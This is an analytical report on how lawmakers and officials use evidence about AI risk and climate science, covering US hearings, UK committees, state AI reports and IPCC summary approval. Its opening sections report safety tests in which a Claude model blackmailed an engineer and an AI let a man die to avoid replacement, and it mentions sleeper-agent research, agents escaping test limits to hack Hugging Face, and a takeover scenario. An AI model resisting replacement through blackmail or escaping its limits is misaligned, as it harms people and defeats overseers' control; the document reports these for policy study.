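Representative Neal Dunn asked about a test in which a Claude model had attempted blackmail. Anthropic described the test in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's safety tests of the model. The testers had Claude act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They designed the test so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. In one version, it attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with decision-makers.

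Clark summarized the test in his opening statement and kept much of this context. He told members that the company was fictional, that the situation was "extreme", and that Anthropic had not yet seen such behaviour in the real world. But he left out that Claude had lacked other options, and he said it had attempted blackmail "in some scenarios" instead of giving a percentage. Much later he warned against letting a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" design its successor. Members therefore never learned how often Claude had attempted blackmail, which made the result sound milder than it was, or how hard the testers had worked to provoke it, which made the result sound worse.

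Dunn described the experiment less precisely. His source was one of Clark's newsletters, and he wasn't sure which company's model it concerned ("I think it was ChatGPT 4, Claude"). He stressed that it was an experiment, but he didn't mention that the company and its emails were fictional, and he objected that Claude had made no effort to verify the damaging information. He also said that Claude had acted "despite clear instructions to the contrary", though Clark's account contains no such instructions. Dunn then asked whether he should worry about his own computer using his banking data against him.

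Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it. The blogger thezvi points out in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that this doesn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry. Publishing a test tells people about a problem but doesn't make it less likely. Clark had said in his opening statement that Anthropic had seen the behaviour only in experiments, which was more relevant, but he didn't repeat it. Dunn said he was "not sure I feel a lot better".

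Krishnamoorthi had already asked about a newer Anthropic experiment, in which an AI called Alex could avoid being replaced by letting a man called Kyle die. He wanted Clark to confirm that Alex had "essentially" killed the man. Clark replied that in extreme tests models "sometimes" take such actions. "So the answer is yes," said Krishnamoorthi, and Clark agreed. The exchange reduced a result that varied from run to run to a single event. That week, Transformer summarized the research for general readers in one sentence and kept the qualification that models did such things "in some experimental settings".

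Later accounts made Dunn's sources sound more scholarly than they were. The commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, wrote that Dunn had asked about an Anthropic paper and a second paper on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when they see a trigger. Dunn had cited only the newsletter. He asked whether Chinese AI could go into "a sleeper mode", and Clark then brought up the research. Anyone who counted citations from Wildeford's account would credit Dunn with two papers he never mentioned.

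### Claims that grew during the hearing

Several other claims became stronger between one speech and the next:

| First version | Later version |
|---|---|
| Beall: "an estimated 100,000" advanced chips were smuggled into China in a year (p. 17) | Beall: "over 100,000" of them reached China (p. 29) |
| Clark: powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" (p. 21) | Clark: powerful AI "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027" (p. 75) |
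| Krishnamoorthi: OpenAI's chief scientist reportedly wanted to build a bunker (p. 6) | Beall: the "architects" of AI systems "are purchasing remote bunkers" (p. 16) |
| Beall: keeping smuggled chips from China is "perhaps one of the most critical national security issues" (p. 29) | Representative Dusty Johnson, citing Beall: the AI race is "the most important national security challenge" (p. 45) |

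Some of these changes may have innocent explanations. Beall may have known about other bunkers, and Johnson may have had Beall's written testimony in mind. Clark also gave a vaguer estimate in between, that very powerful systems would be built in "single-digit years". Still, none of the speakers in the table was trying to discredit the original claim, and in two of the four rows the speaker dropped his own qualification. People seem to state a hedge once and then treat it as understood, so a member who arrived late or read only the later pages would miss it.

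Mahnken spoke most directly about uncertainty, but members made little use of what he said. He opened by saying it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how the competition over AI would develop. When Moulton asked which rules an international agreement on AI should contain, Mahnken started to explain that the uncertainty put any such agreement a long way off. Moulton interrupted to say that time was limited, "so if you don't have an answer", and asked about first steps instead. The interruption was reasonable with only five minutes available, but such limits make a confident date easier for members to use than an explanation of why nobody can give one.

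Staff who write for members have more time, so they sometimes quote sources more carefully. The committee analysis of California's SB 53 had omissions, but it cited page numbers and quoted both sides of the evidence dilemma.

### Letters, debates and a committee report in the UK

On 29 January 2025, Kyle (2025), then the UK technology secretary, enclosed the final version of the International AI Safety Report in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The letter is evidence that Parliament received the report, but not that anyone read it.

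In September 2026 Onwurah wrote to the AI minister about AI safety. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), starts from a "widely reported" incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She asked whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. This doesn't show that she ignored the assessment, because the incident happened in July, five months after the latest edition came out. But members want to ask ministers about what has just happened, so they will often draw on the news rather than a yearly report.

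In debates, members of both Houses often cite people and events. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 cited Anthropic's disclosure of a cyberattack carried out with AI (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In a Lords debate the following June, one peer listed those calling for action: the Pope, the Archbishop of Canterbury, the head of MI5, Anthropic's founders and military chiefs (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such a list shows that prominent people are worried, but not whether they are worried about the same thing or how good their evidence is.

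In the government's reply to a Lords debate in January 2026, the speaker warned that without a shared scientific understanding "we risk underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). This is nearly the evidence dilemma that the International AI Safety Report had set out a year earlier, though the speaker did not name the report in this passage. Officials may have absorbed the idea from the report, which would be conceptual use. But anyone who has to regulate a new technology could reach the same conclusion, and the speaker credited the government's understanding of the risks to work with companies, the national security community and international partners.

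A select committee can consider more evidence than a speaker in a debate. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence for a new AI inquiry on 13 October 2026. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. They put that evidence to representatives of four AI companies straight afterwards, then heard from officials and the government's AI Security Institute. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out only five weeks later, on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including a lack of independent verification, which California's legislators had also left unaddressed.

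The committee first describes the benefits of AI, citing written studies, and then the dangers, citing spoken evidence. It cites a government assessment and an OECD study for the estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Its footnote for the statement that "frontier AI is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks" lists four passages of oral evidence. The footnote doesn't cite the UN panel, which had published almost the same warning in July as a finding of 40 experts. The committee also cites a speech by the head of MI5 as evidence that rogue actors are interested in using AI for biological weapons.

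The committee gives a range for the benefits but states its main warning without one. Two paragraphs later it writes more carefully that the risks "may outpace" people's ability to understand and reduce them. When it converts the range of benefits into money, it gives only the top end, up to £38 billion of extra output a year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. By the same arithmetic, the bottom end is about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years. The words "up to" are accurate and the percentages are in the same sentence, but a minister looking for a line for a speech will probably choose the £400 billion.

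Relying on witnesses is normal for a select committee. The summary of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) likewise introduces its findings with "we heard clear evidence". Oral evidence has an advantage over a document because members can ask a witness what a claim means and put it to somebody who disagrees. It is worse for weighing ten studies with conflicting findings, and what members learn depends on whom the committee invites. They can still learn about a long assessment from a witness who has read it.

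MPs could also get a broader view from their own researchers. The day before the inquiry's first session, the House of Commons Library published *AI safety*, a briefing in which Rough (2026) tells MPs near the start that people disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. The executive summary of the International AI Safety Report doesn't convey that disagreement about loss of control.

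On 30 November 2026, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about companies that use AI to improve AI. Burnham answered by reading from a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before. In the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the passage describes evidence that AI is speeding up the development of new models, followed by the words "How far this goes is highly uncertain". The committee heard this caveat because it was next to the finding in a passage short enough to read aloud, so Burnham would have had to leave it out deliberately.

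Burnham chose to read out the letter rather than the committee's report. Byrne wrote that the report had already set out many of the principles Burnham announced that day, which may be true, but Byrne chaired the committee.

### What state committees leave out

US states have set up committees to study AI, and their reports show which risks officials chose to record. In *Regulating AI* (July 2026), Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues compared these reports with academic research. To find the committees, they combined each state's name with 64 search phrases, as in "Virginia state legislature AI committee", and checked the first ten Google results until they found one. Thirty-one states had a committee, and 18 of those had published a report, ranging from 5 to 100 pages.

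The researchers scored how thoroughly each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, giving zero for no mention, one for a brief mention and two for a substantial discussion. Benefits scored higher than risks. On government services, for example, the 18 reports scored 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 for risks. The reports listed no risks for agriculture.

Migineishvili and colleagues then counted how many of the state reports mentioned each of the 24 categories in the AI Risk Repository, which classifies more than 700 risks from 65 research documents.

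| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

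Three of the 18 reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. (The article's text gives 13% for this category, but no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%.) None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, the kind of risk that members of Congress discussed at length in June 2025. If each report had a 48% chance of mentioning it, the probability that all 18 would omit it would be less than one in 100,000, so chance does not explain the omission.

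The comparison itself is a bigger problem, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The repository's documents were chosen because they classify AI risks, so they list many. A state committee that wants to know whether its agencies should use chatbots has less reason to do so. The share of documents that mention a risk also doesn't measure how likely or serious that risk is. A committee could leave out a risk because it had weighed the evidence and judged it weak, though the researchers found that most discussion of risks was too brief to suggest much weighing of evidence.

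Timing also explains part of the gap. At least 13 of the reports date from 2024 or earlier, before the first full International AI Safety Report, and Vermont's dates from 2020. The sample also includes only one report per state. California's is a 2023 report on the government's use of generative AI, so the sample leaves out the state's 2025 frontier report, which does discuss loss of control. The 0% therefore describes only these 18 reports and doesn't mean that no state has looked at the question.

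The state committees, like the select committee in London, relied heavily on presentations. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. In its report, the committee argues against waiting until generative AI is better understood, because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". The argument resembles one half of the evidence dilemma, but New Jersey used it to support adopting AI faster.

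### A scenario as a rival to the assessment

In April 2025, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*. It is a story told largely month by month, in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the following month that he had read it.

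This is only a self-report, and it doesn't show that the story changed any decision. But few long documents about AI risk are known to have had a reader that senior, and launch-day praise from ministers doesn't show that they read the document. The story format probably helped, because it gives a busy reader a reason to keep reading and connects events that an assessment treats in separate chapters. *AI 2027* depicts faster AI research leading to loss of control, while an official reading the International AI Safety Report has to work out how that might happen.

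The drawback of a story like AI 2027 is that it can only happen one way. The writers said they were unsure about the timing, and their median estimates were later than 2027. But they published their forecasts and probabilities in separate supplements, and someone who reads only the story will remember a single date. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report has the opposite problem. It describes three very different paths for AI progress without ranking them, so it gives readers no date to remember.

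It is hard to tell how far the scenario in *AI 2027* spread. At the June hearing, Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that would soon do their own research and development, and Beall called that point a "very clear red line". Clark gave dates within a few months of 2027. These remarks fit the scenario, but nobody named *AI 2027*, and Clark presented the dates as his own and his company's expectations. AI researchers had also been discussing the same ideas for years.

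The scenario looks like the better format for getting a senior official to start reading, although the evidence comes from only one vice president, and it would take a trial to separate the effect of a story from that of expertise. It is clearly worse at telling that official how likely the events are. A scenario could avoid some of this problem by giving a range of years in its title, just as the AI Security Institute put its uncertainty in the passage that the Prime Minister was going to quote.

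## The climate panel's Summary for Policymakers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has summarized its long assessments for officials since 1990, and researchers have studied these summaries much more closely than any summary of AI research. In each cycle, which can last up to seven years, the panel publishes three main reports: on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (ways to cut emissions). A synthesis report then combines them. The physical science report grew from about 400 pages in 1990 to more than 1,500 in 2021, according to Livingston's chapter *Reports* in a book about the panel.

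Each report comes with a Summary for Policymakers of around 30 pages. Governments approve it line by line, unlike the International AI Safety Report.

### From 1,500 pages to 30

Governments first agree on an outline, so they can ask for subjects they care about and try to keep others out. Scientists then write the chapters, and outside experts review a first draft. Experts and governments review the second draft, around the time the scientists draft the summary. Governments comment on the summary in writing again before the final meeting. According to an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, they sent about 2,600 comments on the 2014 impacts summary, or roughly one for every three words.

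The final meeting usually lasts a week. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how it works. Delegates go through the summary one sentence at a time, while the scientists sit on a podium, answer objections and suggest new wording. If nobody objects, the sentence stands. If a few delegations still object, they join the authors for a "huddle" at the back of the room or in the corridor. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, which can meet for days. If that fails, the rules allow the summary to record the disagreement, for instance in a footnote. But governments are reluctant to be named, so they sometimes agree to delete the sentence or figure instead.

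The chapters limit what governments can write in the summary. References in curly brackets link its statements to the chapters, and the meeting has to agree that the summary is consistent with the full report. Governments "accept" the chapters without editing them line by line, and the authors alone write a longer Technical Summary. Delegates also need the authors' cooperation. In 2014 they nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report, but the authors threatened to resign. One author, the philosopher John Broome, recalled that this "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative".

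Checking the summary against the chapters is much better at preventing false statements than at preventing the deletion of true ones. If governments delete an accurate sentence, the rest of the summary is still consistent with the chapters.

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts and final versions of the eight summaries from 2007 and 2013–14, and found that most grew longer, by 17% to 53%. In the 2014 impacts summary they counted 886 revisions. The summary's authors had made 598 of these before the approval meeting, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. Revisions at the meeting more often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy. Mach and colleagues judged the purpose of each revision themselves, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the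 group that wrote the report, so they were partly assessing their own work.

### Are the summaries hard to read?

Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, compared the panel's 20 summaries from 1990 to 2014 with press coverage of the reports, in a sample of 1,010 texts. They used the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

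score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. An extra tenth of a syllable per word lowers the score about as much as eight extra words per sentence. The summaries averaged 20 and tabloid newspapers 50. Quality newspapers and scientific publications scored in between, with scientific publications closer to the summaries. The 2014 mitigation summary scored 6.7, the lowest in the sample.

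Coverage of the study claimed more than the study had shown. Darby's *'Unreadable' UN science reports hampering climate action* reported that Frank Figge, a director at the business school that employed Barkemeyer, said even papers in scientific journals were easier to read than the summaries. But Barkemeyer and colleagues had not tested any research papers. Their "scientific publications" were news articles and editorials in *Nature* and *Science*. Darby also reported that readers needed a relevant postgraduate qualification to understand the summaries, but a formula based on syllables and sentence length can't measure how much subject knowledge a reader needs.

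Mach and colleagues chose more similar texts for comparison. They compared the eight summaries with summaries of World Bank climate reports and of the US National Climate Assessment, which scientists had written with help from professional editors. Four of the eight had Flesch scores similar to those texts, and four scored notably lower. Mach and colleagues also used five measures from a program called Coh-Metrix:

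- On three of them (how story-like the text is, how simple its sentences are, and how well connecting words link its ideas), the summaries were broadly within the range of the edited texts.
- On a fourth, how much words and ideas recur through the text, some summaries scored higher than the edited texts and some lower.
- On the fifth, how concrete the words are, seven of the eight scored substantially lower, because they used more abstract words and jargon.

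A summary can therefore be both harder to read than an editorial in *Nature* and about as hard as a World Bank summary, since documents of this kind are generally hard to read. In a statement from Carnegie Science, Field said that the panel's reports were "designed for grownups". That is a fair reply to a comparison with tabloids, but it doesn't help an official who can't follow the text.

The two teams disagree more directly about whether government review makes the summaries harder to read. Barkemeyer and colleagues used published accounts of the meetings to classify each one as tense or cooperative, then checked whether the Flesch score had risen:

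| Summary | Meeting | Score rose, per Barkemeyer and colleagues | Score rose, per Mach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 physical science | Tense | No | Yes |
| 2007 impacts | Tense | No | No |
| 2007 mitigation | Cooperative | Yes | No |
| 2007 synthesis | Cooperative | Yes | Yes |
| 2013 physical science | Tense | No | Yes |
| 2014 impacts | Cooperative | Yes | Yes |
| 2014 mitigation | Tense | No | No |
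| 2014 synthesis | Tense | No | No |

Barkemeyer and colleagues' scores fell after every tense meeting and rose after every cooperative one. Mach and colleagues' scores follow this pattern for only five of the eight summaries, which could easily be chance. Mach and colleagues' scores are probably more reliable, because that team consistently left out chapter references and the text in figures and tables, while Barkemeyer and colleagues included some of this material in some versions. Both teams agree that the 2014 mitigation summary became harder to read.

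In *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, a lead author of the panel's 2014 health chapter offers a plausible reason for low readability: authors may avoid clear statements after several rounds of critical comments.

Neither team gave a summary to officials and asked them what it meant. Apart from tests of the panel's calibrated language, there is little evidence about what officials understand. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) reports that UK parliamentarians didn't realise how soon emissions had to peak. Many of them may never have opened the summary, so its wording may not be the reason. Hoesung Lee, who became the panel's chair in 2015, suspected that the problem was the content of the summaries rather than their readability.

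### What users asked for

*The effectiveness of the IPCC communication* (Painter, 2015) describes interviews about the panel's 2013–14 reports with 30 people from government, business, the media, campaign groups and higher education, nearly all based in the UK. Interviewees generally thought the summaries were good science but communicated it poorly, with language and figures too technical for policymakers. The panel discussed early findings from the project at its 2016 expert meeting on communication.

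Many interviewees wanted a "summary of the summary" about two pages long. The physical science group had already published two pages of headline statements with its 2013 summary, and Painter recommended that every group do the same. Painter also advised against giving each chapter its own headline, because what policymakers need to know should come before what scientists find interesting. Most interviewees wanted specialist writers to join the drafting early, as long as scientists and governments had the final say.

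Some users learned about the science without relying on the official summary. Authors presented the reports at events in different countries, and other organisations rewrote the findings for particular readers, such as policymakers in developing countries. Painter judged these rewritten versions very successful, and thought the events could be highly effective when scientists explained the findings in their own words. But under its 2012 communications strategy, the panel did not produce such versions itself, and those by other organisations could not count as its products. Some of the material users found most helpful had therefore never gone through government approval.

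Local officials also had the problem that a global report contains little about their own area. Howarth and Painter (2016), in *Exploring the science–policy interface on climate change*, interviewed seven local policymakers in eastern England and held three workshops in London with 46 academics, practitioners and decision-makers. Participants asked for shorter summaries, a local perspective, and scientists who would work with them to find out how councils use the evidence. Local policymakers rely on figures for things like rainfall and sea level, so a council planning flood defences needs more than a global average.

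Howarth and Painter also describe how climate science reached local officials indirectly. The UK turned the science into national emissions targets, and then into carbon indicators for local authorities. A council officer could therefore act on the science without opening any of the panel's reports.

These studies are better evidence of what irritates readers than of how many readers there are, since both recruited people largely because they already knew or used the reports. They also overlap, because both include Howarth's interviews with local policymakers. People who ask for two pages may not understand them any better than a longer document, and only a trial could show whether they do.

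### What governments took out

The draft of the 2022 mitigation summary referred to "the phase-out of fossil fuels". Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, traced the phrase through the governments' written comments. China proposed replacing it with wording about phasing down "unabated" coal power (coal power without carbon capture) and phasing out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies. Saudi Arabia and India wanted to delete it. In the approved summary, "phase-out" appears only once, applied to "emissions-intensive facilities".

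The deletion mattered for the annual UN climate talks in December 2023, which the United Arab Emirates, an oil producer, presided over. The Emirati president of the talks claimed there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels to limit warming to 1.5 °C, and a spokesperson later defended this as "quoting the science". Hai argues that the presidency could say this partly because of the wording of the panel's report. Fossil fuel producers had lobbied to remove the phrase, and another producer could then treat its absence as a scientific finding.

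Some of the objections may have been reasonable, because "phase-out" can mean ending all use of fossil fuels or only their use without carbon capture. But a government concerned about that ambiguity could have asked for a definition.

Governments cut the 2014 mitigation summary more heavily. They removed three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income, and shortened the section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233. Countries were then negotiating the Paris Agreement, and several did not want the summary to include material that could affect those talks. One scholar publicly criticised how the approval process had changed the section on cooperation. Some press coverage presented this as an attack on the panel, so the scholar had to explain, in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, that the criticism was about that section and not the whole report.

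Most of the sensitive passages stay in the summary, and many get longer. In 2013 the passage on the apparent slowdown in warming grew from 54 words to 128, and in 2014 the one on global economic impacts grew from 113 to 259. Mach and colleagues attribute the large cuts to governments failing to reach consensus.

There is also good evidence that government involvement doesn't consistently make the findings milder. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used AI language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from the panel's reports and from newspapers. The summaries leaned towards the more severe end of the evidence in the Technical Summary but stayed within the accepted ranges. Newspapers leaned further in the same direction. Because authors and governments produce the summary together, the comparison can't show which of them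 caused the shift. It also can't detect deletions, because a deleted claim has no match in the summary.

Hai's analysis of 574 statements suggests that large polluters mostly argued with each other about wording that would place more of the burden on one group of countries, rather than with small, vulnerable countries about how serious climate change is. Large polluters clashed less over findings that were still uncertain, though the effect was small. Hai suggests that uncertainty lets them agree on a weaker interpretation.

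### Do authors favour their own governments?

Most of the changes that Mach and colleagues counted came before the final meeting, when authors were deciding how to respond to written comments. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, tested whether those decisions depended on nationality. They linked each of the 4,954 government comments on the draft 2022 mitigation summary to the chapters behind the passage, and so to the authors responsible for it. They then checked whether the text had changed in response. Authors incorporated 31% of the comments, and 8% led to a deletion.

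Governments were more likely to have a comment incorporated when academics from their own country were among the authors responsible for the passage. Crippa and Bayer's model predicts a 43% chance if none of the authors were academics from that country, and a 63% chance if about a third were. These are model predictions, so they don't match the raw average of 31%. A third is also an unusually large share. For one passage on energy demand, UK academics made up 12% of the author team, which raised the predicted chance for a British comment by about nine percentage points.

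Crippa and Bayer found no clear effect for authors who worked in ministries, companies or other international organisations, so they doubt that governments pressure authors directly. They think academics have career reasons to accept their own government's comments, since governments make prestigious appointments and decide which research areas get funding.

A less worrying explanation is that a country strong in research on buildings, for example, will probably supply more authors on buildings and also send better comments about them, which authors would be right to accept. The model accounts for how good a country's comments are in general and for how readily authors changed each passage, but not for differences in the quality of a country's comments between topics.

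A survey experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning nationalities to invented comments. The 167 participants, all of whom had written for the panel, showed no preference for comments attributed to their own government. The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, and participants decided alone, not in a team as they would at the panel. Still, it was the only test in which the quality of the comments could not explain the result, so favouritism is unproven.

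Almost four in ten of the people who wrote the 2022 mitigation report came from five countries. If a government's comments succeed more often where its own academics are writing, whatever the reason, countries with few scientists have less influence over the text.

### What approval achieves, and what it costs

The main argument for approval is that a government will find it hard to dispute a text it has agreed to. In 2009 the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told a UN summit that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report because they had approved it. The summaries' official status has also been useful to campaign groups, which, De Pryck notes, have used them as evidence in lawsuits over climate change.

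But a government can approve the text and still decline to endorse it. In 2018 the United States joined the consensus on the panel's summary about 1.5 °C of warming, then had a statement added to the meeting's record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate talks later that year, the US, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision that would have "welcomed" the report.

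The benefits of approval are harder to measure than the drawbacks, because nobody knows how many more findings governments would have disputed if they had never approved them. Approval probably helps with the basic science, which delegates rarely need to reopen once they have all agreed to it. It is less worthwhile for findings about who should do what, because governments have the strongest reasons to delete those. Some researchers have proposed drawing more attention to the chapters and the Technical Summary, where governments are less likely to have toned down the language. That would help officials who have time to read them, but most officials don't have time, which is why the summary exists.

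Governments also control the timetable for the panel's reports. At a meeting in Ethiopia in October 2026, they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the next set should come out (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). In early December they agreed a budget for 2027 but again put off a decision on the timetable (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

Governments disagree about whether to finish all three reports in 2028, in time to inform the second review of progress under the Paris Agreement, or to take until 2029. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options under discussion in October. The technical phase of the review ends in June 2028, and the mitigation report would not be ready by then under any of the options. Under the slowest, it would come out in July 2029, more than seven years after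 the last one, which is a long wait in climate policy and would be far too long for AI.

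## Tests of how officials read uncertainty

Governments can spend hours approving one sentence of a climate summary, but officials still have to interpret it. Probability words are easy to misread. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a planned invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount, the Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

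### The climate panel's two scales

The climate panel tries to prevent such misunderstandings by tying its words to ranges of probability:

| Phrase | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "very likely" and "likely". Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, point out that the panel's guidelines explicitly allow this. They suspected most readers would find it confusing, but had no data to test this.

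The panel also rates confidence on a separate five-level scale, from "very low" to "very high" (R Street, *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy*, 2021). Likelihood is the chance that something happens, while confidence reflects how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. For example, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we can have very high confidence in that figure. Someone who knows almost nothing about a new company might also give it a 50% chance of surviving the year, but with low confidence.

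The International AI Safety Report uses words like "likely" without a fixed probability range. Adopting the panel's scale might improve the report, but only if readers use the scale.

### What readers think "very likely" means

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. The sentences used phrases such as "very likely", and the volunteers estimated the probability the authors meant by each. One group saw only the phrases, and another could click a button to open the panel's table of what they mean in numbers. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence, either the panel's own or a narrower one within it.

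| Phrase | Panel's range | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences gave no numbers, the volunteers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Their median for "very likely" was close to the panel's range, but a quarter of them gave estimates below 70%. When the sentences included the panel's numerical ranges, 41% of estimates still fell outside them, down from 53% without the numbers.

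The result for "very unlikely" probably exaggerates the problem. To get equal numbers of each phrase, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences, and some became double negatives. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would "not continue to become more frequent". A volunteer who missed the "not" would have given a high number.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for the panel's meeting on communication, describes a much larger study that found the same pattern. The study had almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, and in all 25 samples people's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. This time, everyone who read sentences without numbers had the panel's table of definitions, but only about 19% of their estimates for "very likely" and 16% for "very unlikely" fell within the panel's ranges. When the sentences included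 the numbers beside the words, these shares rose to about 37% and 32%. A table at the front of a report therefore isn't enough, and repeating the numbers in each sentence helps but doesn't solve the problem.

Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net that some people may have given the wrong number, even with the right one in front of them, because they let their own views of the event influence their answers. The researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions. Consistent with this explanation, misreadings in the 2012 study varied with people's ideology and their beliefs about climate change. The benefit of adding numbers didn't depend on either, which is encouraging for a subject as politically divided as AI.

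Budescu worried that cautious readings, which shift estimates towards 50%, would dilute the panel's message. They do weaken "very likely", but they also make an unlikely risk look bigger. Some experts consider many of the worst AI outcomes improbable, so readers who make this error would overestimate them.

### Changing the definitions

Another option is to change the scale to fit how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked Americans what the phrases meant to them and used the answers to set new ranges. "Very likely" started at 65% in one version and 75% in another. They then tested the new ranges on estimates that British and Australian participants had already given for the panel's sentences. About a quarter of these estimates fell within the panel's ranges, compared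 with 41% to 50% within the new ones.

Part of that gain is automatic, because an estimate is much more likely to fall between 65% and 100% than between 90% and 100%. The wider range also tells the reader less. If "very likely" can mean 70%, authors need another way to say that they are 95% sure. Budescu recommended combining ranges closer to ordinary usage with numbers beside every probability term, and letting authors narrow the numerical range when the evidence allowed.

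Officials who read reports from several sources also face conflicting definitions of the same phrase. Ho and colleagues compared the scales used by US and British intelligence and found different ranges for every phrase. "Very likely" meant 80–95% in the US and 75–85% in Britain. The British range doesn't overlap with the climate panel's, so a British official who knew only one of those definitions would have misread the phrase in reports that used the other.

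The wording of low probabilities can also mislead readers. Juanchich (2020) points out that terms such as "unlikely" draw attention to the possibility that an event won't happen. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that these terms might also make readers doubt the evidence and think that experts disagree. A reader could then overestimate the chance of an event and still feel it isn't worth worrying about.

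Apart from Ho and colleagues' work with intelligence analysts, these experiments tested members of the general public. Officials might do better because they read such documents for a living, or worse because they have stronger views.

### Negotiators at the Paris climate conference

*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 217 policymakers recruited at the 2015 Paris conference. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their country's delegation. The researchers asked them how probable it was that the world would warm by less than 2 °C, 2–3 °C, 3–4 °C, or more than 4 °C by 2100. They then showed each person a chart of forecasts from the major climate models for one path of future emissions, and asked for the four probabilities again, assuming that path.

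Each policymaker saw one of three charts, chosen at random. The simplest showed the models' average and a box covering the middle 90% of forecasts. Another added a dot for every model outside the box. The most detailed had a dot for every model.

If you accept the emissions path and have no special knowledge of the models, the sensible answer is to repeat their forecast. Only 19% of the policymakers did so almost exactly. Another 61% moved towards the forecast, and 18% didn't change any of their four answers. On average, the policymakers' new answers stayed closer to their earlier beliefs than to the forecast. Among 140 business students who took the same test, 25% adopted the forecast almost exactly, and the group as a whole moved further towards it than the policymakers did.

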